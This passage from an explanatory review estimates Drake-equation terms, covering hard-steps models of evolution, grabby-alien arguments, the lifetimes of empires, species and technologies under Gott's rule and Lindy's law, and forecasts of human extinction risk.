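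Carter had only the first row to work from and estimated one or two steps. He suggested that these were the origin of the genetic code and the last breakthrough in the development of the brain. The low number surprised him, because the fossil record seemed to show steady progress that would need dozens of steps. He proposed two explanations. The climate might turn hostile sooner than he had assumed, as later models confirmed, or many of the developments that look like progress, such as the placenta, might have been unnecessary.

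### Five or six steps

In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter returned to the question with a window of about six billion years, of which one billion remained. That gave a value of n between four and eight. He then checked whether the candidate steps were evenly spaced, using a list adapted from the palaeontologist William Schopf:

1. the origin of life, too early to date;
2. cyanobacteria, the microbes that first released oxygen, about 3.5 billion years ago;
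3. eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, between 2.5 and 1.8 billion years ago;
4. sexual reproduction, about 1.2 billion years ago;
5. large multicellular animals, about 0.6 billion years ago;
6. intelligence, now.

The average gap between the dated steps is about 0.8 billion years, close to the one billion that Carter thought remained. He concluded that there were five hard steps if all of evolution took place on Earth, and six if life began on Mars.

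The newer climate studies weaken the match but do not destroy it, because with six hard steps, about 13 per cent of successful planets would still have 1.8 billion years left. But it is easy to pick half a dozen evenly spaced milestones out of four billion years of history. If disasters sometimes undo a step, that would also upset the spacing, because the planets that succeed will tend to be those where the next step came quickly, before a disaster could strike. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022) deals with this possibility.

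The number of steps also affects the evidence about the origin of life. Kipping assumes two slow processes, the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence, and gets odds of 13 to 1 that life begins quickly. If there are n slow steps in all, the same geometry gives odds of T/(nt), where t is the time life took to appear. With five steps, the odds fall to about 5 to 1.

### How long each step typically takes

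Earlier work using Carter's method assumed that some evolutionary steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead chose the steps in advance and used their dates to estimate how long each one typically takes, without assuming that any of them was hard.

"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" models up to four transitions that humans needed and whose difficulty is unknown: the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence now. It leaves out multicellular life because that has arisen more than 40 times. Its main case assumes that Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years.

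For each transition they used a log-uniform prior on the typical waiting time, ranging from a few minutes, the time a fast bacterium might take to divide, to ten billion billion years. They allowed such long waits because a transition might need a precise combination of features. If each feature has an even chance of being right, every added feature halves the chance of getting the whole combination right.

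Like Spiegel and Turner, they corrected for the selection effect by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that every transition fits in the window. After this correction, the dates are strong evidence against short waits, so a step that took a billion years on Earth almost certainly doesn't have a typical wait of 100 million years. But long waits remain consistent with the dates and, as with the origin of life, one very long wait fits them about as well as another.

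The table shows how the dates changed the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 per cent chance of completing the steps, and the probability that it has more than a one-in-a-trillion chance.

| Transitions included | Better than 1%: before | After | Better than one in a trillion: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 6% |
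| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

Including all four transitions gives an 89 per cent probability that the chance of intelligent life evolving is below one in a trillion trillion, which would probably make humans the only civilisation in the observable universe.

This result depends on both the dates and the prior. The dates are strong evidence that the steps do not usually happen quickly, provided they could have happened at any time. How far below 1 per cent the chance lies depends mainly on the longest wait the prior allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that, with three transitions, even a maximum wait of 40 billion years gives only a 10 per cent probability that the chance of intelligence is better than one in ten. Raising that probability to 50 per cent requires a maximum of about six billion years, little more than the habitable window.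 They think no one knows enough biology to set such a low limit, which seems fair.

Uncertainty about the dates weakens the conclusion much more. In one test, they allowed the origin of life to have taken anywhere from zero to 900 million years, and the emergence of eukaryotes anywhere from 800 million to 2.8 billion years. This gave a 16 per cent probability that the chance of success for those two transitions exceeds 1 per cent, and a 54 per cent probability that it exceeds one in a trillion. They also concede that anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, would conclude that intelligence evolves readily.

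### Why humans are early in the history of the universe

Intelligence arrived late in Earth's history but may have arrived early in the universe's. The smallest stars burn for up to 20 trillion years, about 2,000 times as long as the Sun. Suppose a planet's chance of producing intelligence rises as T to the power n, where T is the time it stays habitable and n is the number of hard steps required. A planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as Earth is then 10,000 times more likely to produce intelligence if there are two hard steps, and a trillion times more likely if there are six. Nearly all civilisations should then arise around small stars in the far future, yet humans exist now, when the universe is only 13.8 billion years old.

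In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) calculated that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Hanson, the economist who led the work, coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space.

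"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that some civilisations, which it calls "grabby", expand at great speed, never die out and prevent new ones from arising in the space they take. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any species that finds itself in empty space must have evolved before they arrived, so it will seem early.

Hanson and colleagues estimated the model's three numbers from observation. They based the number of hard steps on Earth's history, taking six as a middle value and three to 12 as plausible. They estimated the rate at which grabby civilisations appear by assuming that humanity's date is typical for the birth of one. They inferred the speed of expansion from the lack of any visible trace of these civilisations in the sky. If grabby civilisations spread slowly, their territory should already look huge from Earth.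 If they spread at more than about half the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their territory, so few species ever see them before they arrive.

From these estimates they concluded that:

- grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume;
- each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies;
- humanity's descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

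The model also limits how common quiet civilisations can be. With six hard steps, another civilisation is likely to have arisen in our Galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one. For one to be active there now, the ratio must exceed ten million, assuming a quiet civilisation typically lasts a million years. Someone who gives humanity a one in 100 chance of expanding through space should therefore conclude that probably no other civilisation has ever arisen in the Galaxy. The more likely humanity is to survive and expand, the fewer neighbours we should expect to find.

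The argument depends on the assumption that small stars can support intelligent life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, starting from the same puzzle, conclude that red dwarfs must be more than 10,000 times less favourable to complex life than the Sun. If only stars like the Sun count, and there are two or three hard steps, the date of humanity's arrival is at most mildly surprising and needs no special explanation. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life elsewhere must follow a path much like Earth's. There is little evidence to settle the dispute, so Hanson and colleagues' numbers are best treated as conditional on small stars being habitable and the steps being hard.

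### Delays caused by the Earth itself

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence usually evolves quickly because he could think of nothing that would have delayed it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that geologists have an obvious candidate, since Earth was unfit for humans for most of its history, mainly because it lacked oxygen.

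The air held almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it reached roughly today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago. People can live permanently with a little over half of today's level, but fire in the open air needs about 88 per cent. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Eukaryotes need far less oxygen, perhaps as little as a thousandth of 1 per cent of today's level, but even they probably could not have existed before the first rise.

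In this account, each transition happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it. If the window for intelligence opened 400 million years ago and will stay open for another 1.8 billion, humans appeared less than a fifth of the way through. An arrival this early is not evidence that the last stage was hard.

The argument for hard steps also relies on each step having happened only once. Many useful traits have evolved repeatedly. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and complex multicellular bodies at least five. By contrast, living eukaryotes, animals, and the microbes that make oxygen by photosynthesis are three groups that each descend from a single ancestor. Mills and colleagues offer two reasons why a transition might look unique without being improbable.

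Other lineages may have died out without trace. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because a cell swallowed a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

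The other reason is that the first lineage to take an evolutionary step may stop others from taking it. It can occupy the available living space, or change the environment that made the step possible. For example, the oxygen that living things released destroyed the conditions in which life began. Intelligence could be another case. Crows and octopuses use tools, and modern humans may have driven out the Neanderthals, a species with a similar kind of mind.

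Given these possibilities, the fact that a step happened only once is weak evidence that it was hard, but the possibilities do not show that it was easy. Eyes and multicellular bodies evolved repeatedly, so they almost certainly do not limit f_i. No one has found a second origin of eukaryotes or a second species that built radio telescopes.

In 2007 Carter argued that because living things produced oxygen, its rise may have been a consequence of a hard step, such as the evolution of cyanobacteria or of sex. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues later tested the role of oxygen by assuming that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve before them. This made short waits much more probable, but over 60 per cent of the probability still went to chances below one in a trillion.

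Mills and colleagues also have to explain why oxygen took billions of years to build up, rather than millions or trillions. Humans could have appeared on a much younger Earth if it had taken only millions, and would not exist if it had taken trillions. This is a milder form of the coincidence that puzzled Carter. The slow cooling of Earth's interior, which takes billions of years, may have controlled the rise of oxygen, and that would make the coincidence less strange. Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model. Both accounts fit the dates reasonably well, so the dates alone are not enough to tell which is right.

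### What would separate the two accounts

The Habitable Worlds Observatory, or a telescope like it, could test part of the dispute by examining the air of other Earth-like planets:

| Hypothesis | What astronomers should find on Earth-like planets |
|---|---|
| The origin of life is a hard step | Hardly any signs of life |
| Life starts easily, but photosynthesis that makes oxygen is a hard step | Signs of microbial life, hardly ever with oxygen |
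| There are no hard steps | Young planets without oxygen, older ones with some, the oldest with a lot |

Suppose the telescope examines 25 planets at random ages. If they all follow Earth's history, about 11 should have easily detectable oxygen, since Earth's air has had that much oxygen for 44 per cent of the planet's history. If photosynthesis is a hard step, the expected number is close to zero. Several clear detections would be nearly conclusive evidence that it is not a hard step. Finding none would be harder to interpret, because the planets might differ from Earth in ways unrelated to evolution.

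Finding oxygen on other planets would not show whether the later steps were hard, because eukaryotes, sex and intelligence leave no clear mark on a planet's air. A Galaxy full of oxygen-rich planets could still have only one civilisation. For those steps, as for the origin of life, a second independent origin would be much better evidence than an earlier date that the step is easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even if eukaryotes were three billion years old, waits of more than a trillion years for them to evolve would still be possible.

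Mills and colleagues also predict that if there are no hard steps, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. That holds only if technology lasts. *The Long-term Persistence Of Microbial Biospheres Introduces A Temporal Bias* (Cowing, 2026) reports on a preprint proposing that microbes account for most of an inhabited planet's history and technology for very little. Earth has had microbes for about four billion years and radio for about a century. If every living planet stayed habitable for six billion years and eventually produced a civilisation that was detectable for 10,000 years, astronomers would see technology on only one in 600,000 of them at any time. Finding living planets without technology would therefore provide almost no evidence about f_i, unless civilisations last for many millions of years.

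*Is a nearby advanced alien civilization out there waiting to pounce* (NAU Review, 2026) describes a 2026 study led by Chris Doughty of Northern Arizona University, who suggests that evolution advances with the total amount of photosynthesis on a planet, not with time alone. On Earth, plants and microbes fixed about 24 trillion trillion grams of carbon before efficient land plants evolved, and another 70 trillion trillion before humans did. Doughty's team used climate simulations to estimate the total for TRAPPIST-1e, a planet 40 light-years away that orbits a red dwarf. The estimate was 21 per cent of Earth's total, although the planet is several billion years older. That is less than Earth's total when efficient land plants evolved, so any life there may still be microbial. The team expects the same of most of the 28 other nearby planets it considered.

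Nobody has tested this hypothesis on a second living planet, and it leaves open whether intelligence would follow once a planet had accumulated enough photosynthesis. But it can be combined with the hard-steps model. If the rate of each step depends on the amount of photosynthesis, the chance of completing n steps scales as total photosynthesis to the power n. TRAPPIST-1e's chance so far would be about 4 per cent of Earth's with two hard steps and 0.04 per cent with five. Dim light delays evolution on planets around red dwarfs but doesn't prevent it, because these stars last so long. TRAPPIST-1e could match Earth's total within a few tens of billions of years, so Hanson's puzzle about why humans are so early would remain.

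### A range for f_i

The hard-steps formula converts these disagreements into values of f_i. The origin of life belongs to f_l, so only later steps count towards f_i. The table assumes that life begins early in the window and that all hard steps are equally hard.

| Hard steps after the origin of life | Each typically takes 10 times the window | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
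| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The newer estimates of Earth's future point to the middle rows, while the older estimate points to the bottom one. Mills and colleagues' account corresponds to the top row, which the evidence does not exclude. The dates do not show which column is right, or whether the columns should stop at 1,000.

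A reasonable working range for f_i is therefore from about one in a trillion to 1, with most of the weight below 1 per cent. The lower end is a judgement, and it should be much lower for anyone who accepts Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' prior. Drake's value of 1 is possible only if every later step is easy. Because the last step and technology have the same date, anyone who uses this range should set f_c close to 1 to avoid counting the same obstacle twice.

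Given the earlier planet counts, survival matters if between about one in ten and one in a billion habitable planets produce a civilisation. If life begins on all habitable planets, those fractions cover eight of the 12 factors of ten in this range for f_i. Humans are probably alone in the Galaxy if f_i is in the lowest three, and a lower f_l would make this true for more of the range.

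## Lifetimes of past societies, species and technologies

Planet counts and the dates of evolutionary events help estimate Γ, the birth rate of civilisations, but not L, the average time a civilisation stays detectable. We have no direct evidence of L because the only technological civilisation we know of, our own, has used radio for about a century and still exists. Estimates of L therefore use the lifetimes of things that have ended, such as empires and species, or the age of human technology alone.

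### States and empires

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, found it odd that astronomers treated L as the great unknown when historians had thousands of years of data. Shermer (2002), in *Why ET Hasn't Called*, added up the durations of 60 civilisations, including Sumeria, eight dynasties of Egypt, Rome, nine dynasties of China and six modern states. The total was 25,234 years, an average of 421 each. The 28 that arose after the fall of Rome averaged 304 years. His values for the other terms in the Drake equation multiply to 0.008 a year, so N is 3.4 with the longer average and 2.4 with the shorter. With a lifetime of 50,000 years, which he gives as the average of astronomers' guesses, N would be 400.

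Shermer counted surviving states from their founding to the present, which makes the average too low. A state founded in 1776 could add at most 226 years to his total, however long it eventually lasts. If a state's yearly risk of ending is constant, a better estimate is the total number of years divided by the number of states that have ended. If six of the 28 later states still existed, that gives 8,526 / 22, or about 390 years. At least part of the apparent decline in modern lifetimes comes from how he counted surviving states.

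Larger datasets give similar averages. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found that 168 empires from the last five thousand years lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210. An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman found an average of about 220 years for 41 ancient empires.

In both studies the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard rate would produce. In Ciliberti's data, the chance that an empire lasts at least t years is about e^(−t/298). About 3.5 per cent of the 168 empires, or six, should therefore last 1,000 years, and five did. An old empire is no less likely to fall in a given year than a new one. The chance that an empire lasts 10,000 years is about three in a million billion.

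Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a young state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity as possible reasons for the rise. They studied 324 pre-modern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Because the risk levels off, a few states last much longer than the rest, whereas a person's risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years and hardly anyone lives past 100.

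Neither study found that the risk falls with age. This matters because a very large L requires a minority of civilisations that last far longer than the rest, as in the two-group formula. States show no sign of such a minority, but the records cover only 5,000 years, so they could not show a fall in risk that begins after 10,000.

The data also depend on what historians count as a state and as an ending. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021. It leaves out 30 others because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. These include Elam and the Venetian Empire, two of the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data. Ciliberti's source treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one.

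Endings in Kemp's list include total collapses, a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, and Rome's change from republic to empire. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge offers a stricter version that counts only losses of independence lasting more than 25 years. CSER warns users not to confuse states with societies or civilisations.

Most importantly, a technology can outlast the state that used it. Germany had radio under the Kaiser, and Germans went on broadcasting after the fall of the empire, the Weimar Republic and the Third Reich. A distant astronomer would have seen hardly any interruption.

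In *Are We Alone in the Cosmos?*, Shermer answers this objection by saying that a particular political entity pays for the search for other civilisations, and that contact will not happen if that entity goes extinct. This answer would work if N counted search programmes, or beacons maintained by a single government. But N counts civilisations with detectable technology, and a change of government does not make a radar transmitter harder to detect.

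A planet's technology would outlast the typical state on it even if nobody founded new states. Suppose a planet has 200 states with radio that end independently of one another, each with a constant hazard rate and an average lifetime of 300 years. The last one would survive for about 1,760 years on average. In reality new states replace old ones, so L depends on events that would end all of them at once. None of the endings in Kemp's list was such an event.

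Longer-lived states don't necessarily leave longer-lasting artefacts either. Balbi and Ćirković point out that the pyramids, built by a long-lived civilisation, and the walls of Cuzco, built by a fairly short-lived one, are both still standing.

### Mammals and hominins

Species last far longer than states. Palaeontologists usually report extinction rates, and if the rate is constant, the average duration of a species is one divided by that rate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects several published rates, which the table converts into durations.

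| Group and method | Extinctions per million species-years | Average duration (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals, highest fossil estimate | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Mammals of the last 66 million years, fossils | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Primates, family trees built from DNA | 0.22–0.36 | 2.8–4.6 |
| Mammals, family trees built from DNA | 0.023 | 43 |

Some biologists think DNA from living species cannot give reliable extinction rates, so the fossil estimates of species lifetimes, roughly 0.6 to 2.5 million years, are safer to use.

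Hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) seem to have died out faster than most mammals. Their species span a median of 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. If the risk of extinction is constant over time, the mean lifetime is the median divided by 0.69, or 0.9 to 1.4 million years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000.

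If a species' risk of extinction per year is constant, a species that invents radio when it is 200,000 years old can still expect to survive for another full average species lifetime. However, using a species' duration as L assumes that technology doesn't affect survival and that the species stays detectable until it dies out. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Technology brings new dangers, but humans also have a huge population, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, which makes extinction from natural causes less likely. Even the hominin figures don't reflect natural causes alone, because our ancestors probably drove some of the other hominins to extinction.

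### What the age of our species implies

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also used the age of our species to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the chance of extinction is μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humans would have had only a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The true rate is therefore almost certainly lower.

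To bound the extinction rate, they chose a probability, p, and solved for the rate μ at which humanity would have had only that probability of surviving this long. This gives μ = ln(1/p) / t, where t is the time since humanity began. They repeated the calculation for several starting dates because anthropologists disagree about when that was.

| Starting point | Years of survival | Highest yearly risk if p is 1 in 10 | Highest yearly risk if p is 1 in a million |
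|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. The method also covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of, which a list of known dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes would miss.

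Inferring a species' safety from its long past has an obvious weakness, the observer selection effect. Only a species that has survived long enough to invent science can ask how long it has survived, so its long past might just be a precondition for asking.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a second event, when a species becomes able to study its own past. In their simplest model, this event happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if it typically takes billions of years to happen, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

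The selection effect is weak here because species that survived a high risk of extinction would be young. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, the few species that invented science would have to do so in about 1,000 years. Their scientists would find a short fossil record of their own species, whereas human scientists have found a long one.

The argument fails if science always takes a fixed time to appear. If that time is 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 years of human survival count as evidence, and the bound weakens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300. Models in which science needs many steps, or becomes steadily more likely, come close to this result only with about 15 steps or a very steep increase, and science would then have less than a one in a trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years.

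Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, but these became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, chance presumably played a part in the timing. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that the climate may have partly determined the timing.

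Other evidence supports the bound. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every six million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. One estimate is that very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, which would break the bound of 1 in 87,000 if each one killed everybody. But humans survived the largest eruption of the last two million years, 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

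If natural disasters were the only danger, and other planets are about as safe as Earth, L would probably be at least 87,000 years. If L is short, the cause must then be something civilisations do, such as destroying themselves or ceasing to emit signals. Human survival so far is no guide to dangers as new as nuclear weapons, so estimating those dangers requires forecasts.

### Gott's rule

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last from its age alone. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on societal collapse, describes his reasoning. If someone observes a thing at no special moment in its life, there is a 95 per cent chance that the moment falls in the middle 95 per cent of that life.

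Let t be the age so far and f the fraction of the total lifetime that has passed. The total is t/f, so the time remaining is t(1 − f)/f. The two ends of the range are:

- if f is 0.975, the time remaining is t × 0.025 / 0.975, or t/39;
- if f is 0.025, the time remaining is t × 0.975 / 0.025, or 39t.

Gott's rule is that, with 95 per cent confidence, a thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. He applied it to Stonehenge, the Soviet Union, the journal *Nature* and the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. The rule gives the Wall between ten weeks and 312 more years, and it fell 20 years later. Because the range is so wide, this correct prediction is only weak evidence for the rule.

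Radio technology is about 100 years old, so the rule gives it between 2.6 and 3,900 more years, and an even chance of more than another 100. The result depends heavily on the choice of starting point:

| What Gott's rule is applied to | Age (years) | Time remaining, 95 per cent range (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100 | 2.6 to 3,900 |
| Writing | 5,000 | 130 to 195,000 |
| Our species | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million |

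Measuring age in births instead of years also changes the answer. About 60 billion people have been born so far. If we are not among the first 5 per cent of all humans, the total will be at most 1.2 trillion, which a population of ten billion would reach in about 9,000 years. The same reasoning applied to years gives our species up to 3.8 million more years. The rule does not specify which measure to use.

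Critics also deny that the present is a random moment in a civilisation's lifetime. People started asking how long radio civilisations last within decades of inventing radio. If most civilisations ask this question when they are young, the rule will usually underestimate how long they have left.

The physicist Carlton Caves objected that Gott's rule ignores what we already know. Applied to a woman on her fiftieth birthday, it gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Gott's defenders reply that the rule applies only when we have no idea how long such things usually last. Civilisations probably don't meet this condition, since we know something about the dangers they face and can see which are growing.

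The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Christian Robert make a more basic objection. For anything that ends, the rule gives a correct range at 95 per cent of the moments in its life, but that doesn't mean the range has a 95 per cent chance of being correct at this particular moment. Calculating that chance requires a prior for the total lifetime, and a log-uniform prior gives Gott's figures.

People who accept the self-indication assumption must also reject the rule. If its population is steady, a civilisation that lasts ten times as long has ten times as many moments at which somebody could ask the question, and this exactly cancels the extra weight the rule gives to short lifetimes.

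Even if the rule is sound, it gives no usable value for L, because L is a mean. By Gott's reasoning, the chance that something t years old will last more than T years in total is t/T. Every additional factor of ten in T adds the same amount to the mean, so the mean is infinite unless lifetimes have a maximum. If the maximum is ten billion years, the mean for radio technology is about 1,900 years, though there is an even chance that it lasts less than 200. This forecast is for humans, so it is an estimate of L only if humans are typical.

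### Lindy's law

Lindy's law holds that the expected remaining life of a technology or idea is proportional to its age, so a book in print for 50 years should stay in print longer than one published last year. The law doesn't apply to states and species if their hazard rate is constant, because their expected remaining life is then the same at every age.

Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, apply the law to technoemissions, which are signs of technology that somebody has to keep running, such as a radio beacon but not a derelict probe. A transmitter uses more energy the longer it operates, so they expect long-lived emissions to be rarer than short-lived ones. But a civilisation that has managed to power a transmitter for a long time can probably continue to do so.

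Under the law, the expected remaining life is always a times the present age. The probability density of lifetimes must then be proportional to L^(−α), where L is the lifetime of a single emission, not an average, and α = 2 + 1/a. If α is 3, a is 1, so something 100 years old should last another 100 years on average.

The law requires an α above 2 if the mean remaining life is proportional to age, but only an α above 1 if the median is. In Gott's rule α is 2, so the median remaining life equals the age and the mean is infinite. An α of 1 gives the log-uniform distribution. The table shows what each exponent implies for a technology that has already lasted 100 years, if nothing lasts more than a billion years.

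| α | Chance of reaching 1,000 years | Chance of reaching 10,000 years | Chance of reaching a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 71% | 43% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.01% | One in 100 million |

Balbi and Grimaldi asked how long an emission would probably last if astronomers detected one. They considered lifetimes L from one year to a billion years, distributed as L^(−α). If emissions start at a steady rate, the chance of detecting one is proportional to its lifetime, so the lifetimes of detected emissions follow a distribution proportional to L^(1−α).

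If α is 1, every lifetime up to a billion years is equally likely, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the detected emission lasts more than ten million years. If α is 3, the distribution is proportional to 1/L², and there is a 95 per cent chance that the emission lasts less than 20 years. Short emissions are then so much more numerous that it makes little difference that each long one is more likely to be detected. This second result contradicts the usual expectation, which Balbi himself had supported with Ćirković, that any signal astronomers detect will be very old.

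The figure of 20 years depends on setting the shortest possible lifetime at one year. For an α of 3, the limit is 20 times the minimum, so a minimum of 100 years would give a limit of 2,000. With a minimum of one year, only one emission in 10,000 would last a century, as human radio already has. Human radio may be a rare exception, but more probably a whole planet's use of radio is a different kind of thing from a single emission, since one civilisation may switch thousands of transmitters on and off.

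When α is 2 or more, about ten billion emissions, or roughly one a year, must have begun over the Galaxy's history for one to be detectable now. When α is 1, a few hundred are enough. The argument from energy requirements is a good reason to expect an α above 1, but it does not show whether α is 1.2 or 3, and the number of emissions needed depends mostly on that.

### From each class to a value of N

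The table gives an L for each class and the resulting N at a birth rate of 0.1 civilisations a year, which is close to the most optimistic rate for planets of Sun-like stars alone. The rows for Balbi and Grimaldi's model use the mean of their distribution and count each emission as a civilisation.

| Reference class | L (years) | N if Γ is 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, α = 3 (Balbi and Grimaldi) | 2 | 0.2 |
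| Human radio so far | 100 | 10 |
| Gott's rule, radio, 95 per cent range of total lifetime | 103 to 4,000 | 10 to 400 |
| 168 empires (Ciliberti) | 298 | 30 |
| 60 civilisations (Shermer) | 421 | 42 |
| Natural hazards only, from the age of our species (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | At least 87,000 | At least 8,700 |
| Hominin species | 0.9 to 1.4 million | 90,000 to 140,000 |
| Mammal species, from fossils | 0.6 to 2.5 million | 60,000 to 250,000 |
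| Log-uniform lifetimes, α = 1 (Balbi and Grimaldi) | 48 million | 4.8 million |

The choice of reference class changes N by a factor of 24 million. Empires deserve the least weight, because technology routinely outlives them. The figures for species are better treated as estimates of how long a civilisation could survive natural hazards. It would count towards N for that long only if it also avoided destroying itself and stayed detectable throughout.

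At this birth rate, every row except the first implies that the Galaxy almost certainly has other civilisations. The choice of class matters much more at lower birth rates. If one civilisation arises every 100,000 years, the lifetimes of empires give an N of 0.003, so humans are almost certainly alone in the Galaxy, whereas the lifetimes of mammal species give an N of 6 to 25, so there are almost certainly others.

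## Forecasts and simulations of our own survival

The record of past species can't be used to estimate the dangers that people created in the last century, so researchers estimate how long humans are likely to last from now. They use that estimate as a value for L because they have no other technological species to study.

Estimates made this way have tended to reflect the danger that worried people most at the time. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu note that much of the early speculation about L dates from the Cold War, when nuclear catastrophe seemed imminent. Gertz recalls that three early advocates of the search for other civilisations, Sebastian von Hoerner, John Billingham and Barney Oliver, thought up to 99 per cent of civilisations would destroy themselves before making contact. Shklovskii, Sagan's co-author, eventually decided that all civilisations promptly destroy themselves, and renounced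 the search. More recent authors have focused on biotechnology, falling birth rates or artificial intelligence (AI) instead of nuclear war.

### From one species to all

A forecast of human survival helps us estimate L only if other civilisations face similar risks. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, see no reason to think they do. They point out that this objection applies to pessimists about humanity's future as much as to optimists.

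Generalising from humans to other civilisations is easier to defend if the danger comes from something all civilisations share. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, makes the most careful attempt to identify such a danger. Anything that evolves has to pass on instructions for building the next generation, and no copying process is perfect. Every intelligent species should therefore have hereditary diseases and a strong motive to learn to alter its genes, and the same knowledge would let its members create diseases. Sotos expects a civilisation to gain this knowledge before it settles other planets, which is much harder, so all its members would still be living on one planet when the danger arose.

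Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, makes a weaker case for falling birth rates as a threat to survival. He assumes that women will eventually have 1.35 children each on average, well below the 2.1 that keeps a population steady. The world's population would then fall to ten million by about 2550 and 10,000 by about 3000. He sees no reason why other civilisations would escape the same decline once they had medicine, contraception and comfortable lives.

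But family size varies, and children partly inherit or learn their parents' preferences. Any group that went on having large families would make up a growing share of the population, so Dougan must assume that no such group exists for a thousand years. He must also assume that comfort and contraception affect other species much as they affect humans.

### What forecasters expect

The best-known forecast is in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, cite this as the chance that humanity will be destroyed, but Ord's definition is broader. It also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a future in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects, for example under a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A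 planet ruled by such a tyranny could remain detectable for a very long time, so part of the one-in-six risk would not shorten L. Ord's figures are personal judgements, and he puts the risk from AI at about 10 per cent, from engineered pandemics at about 3 per cent and from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent.

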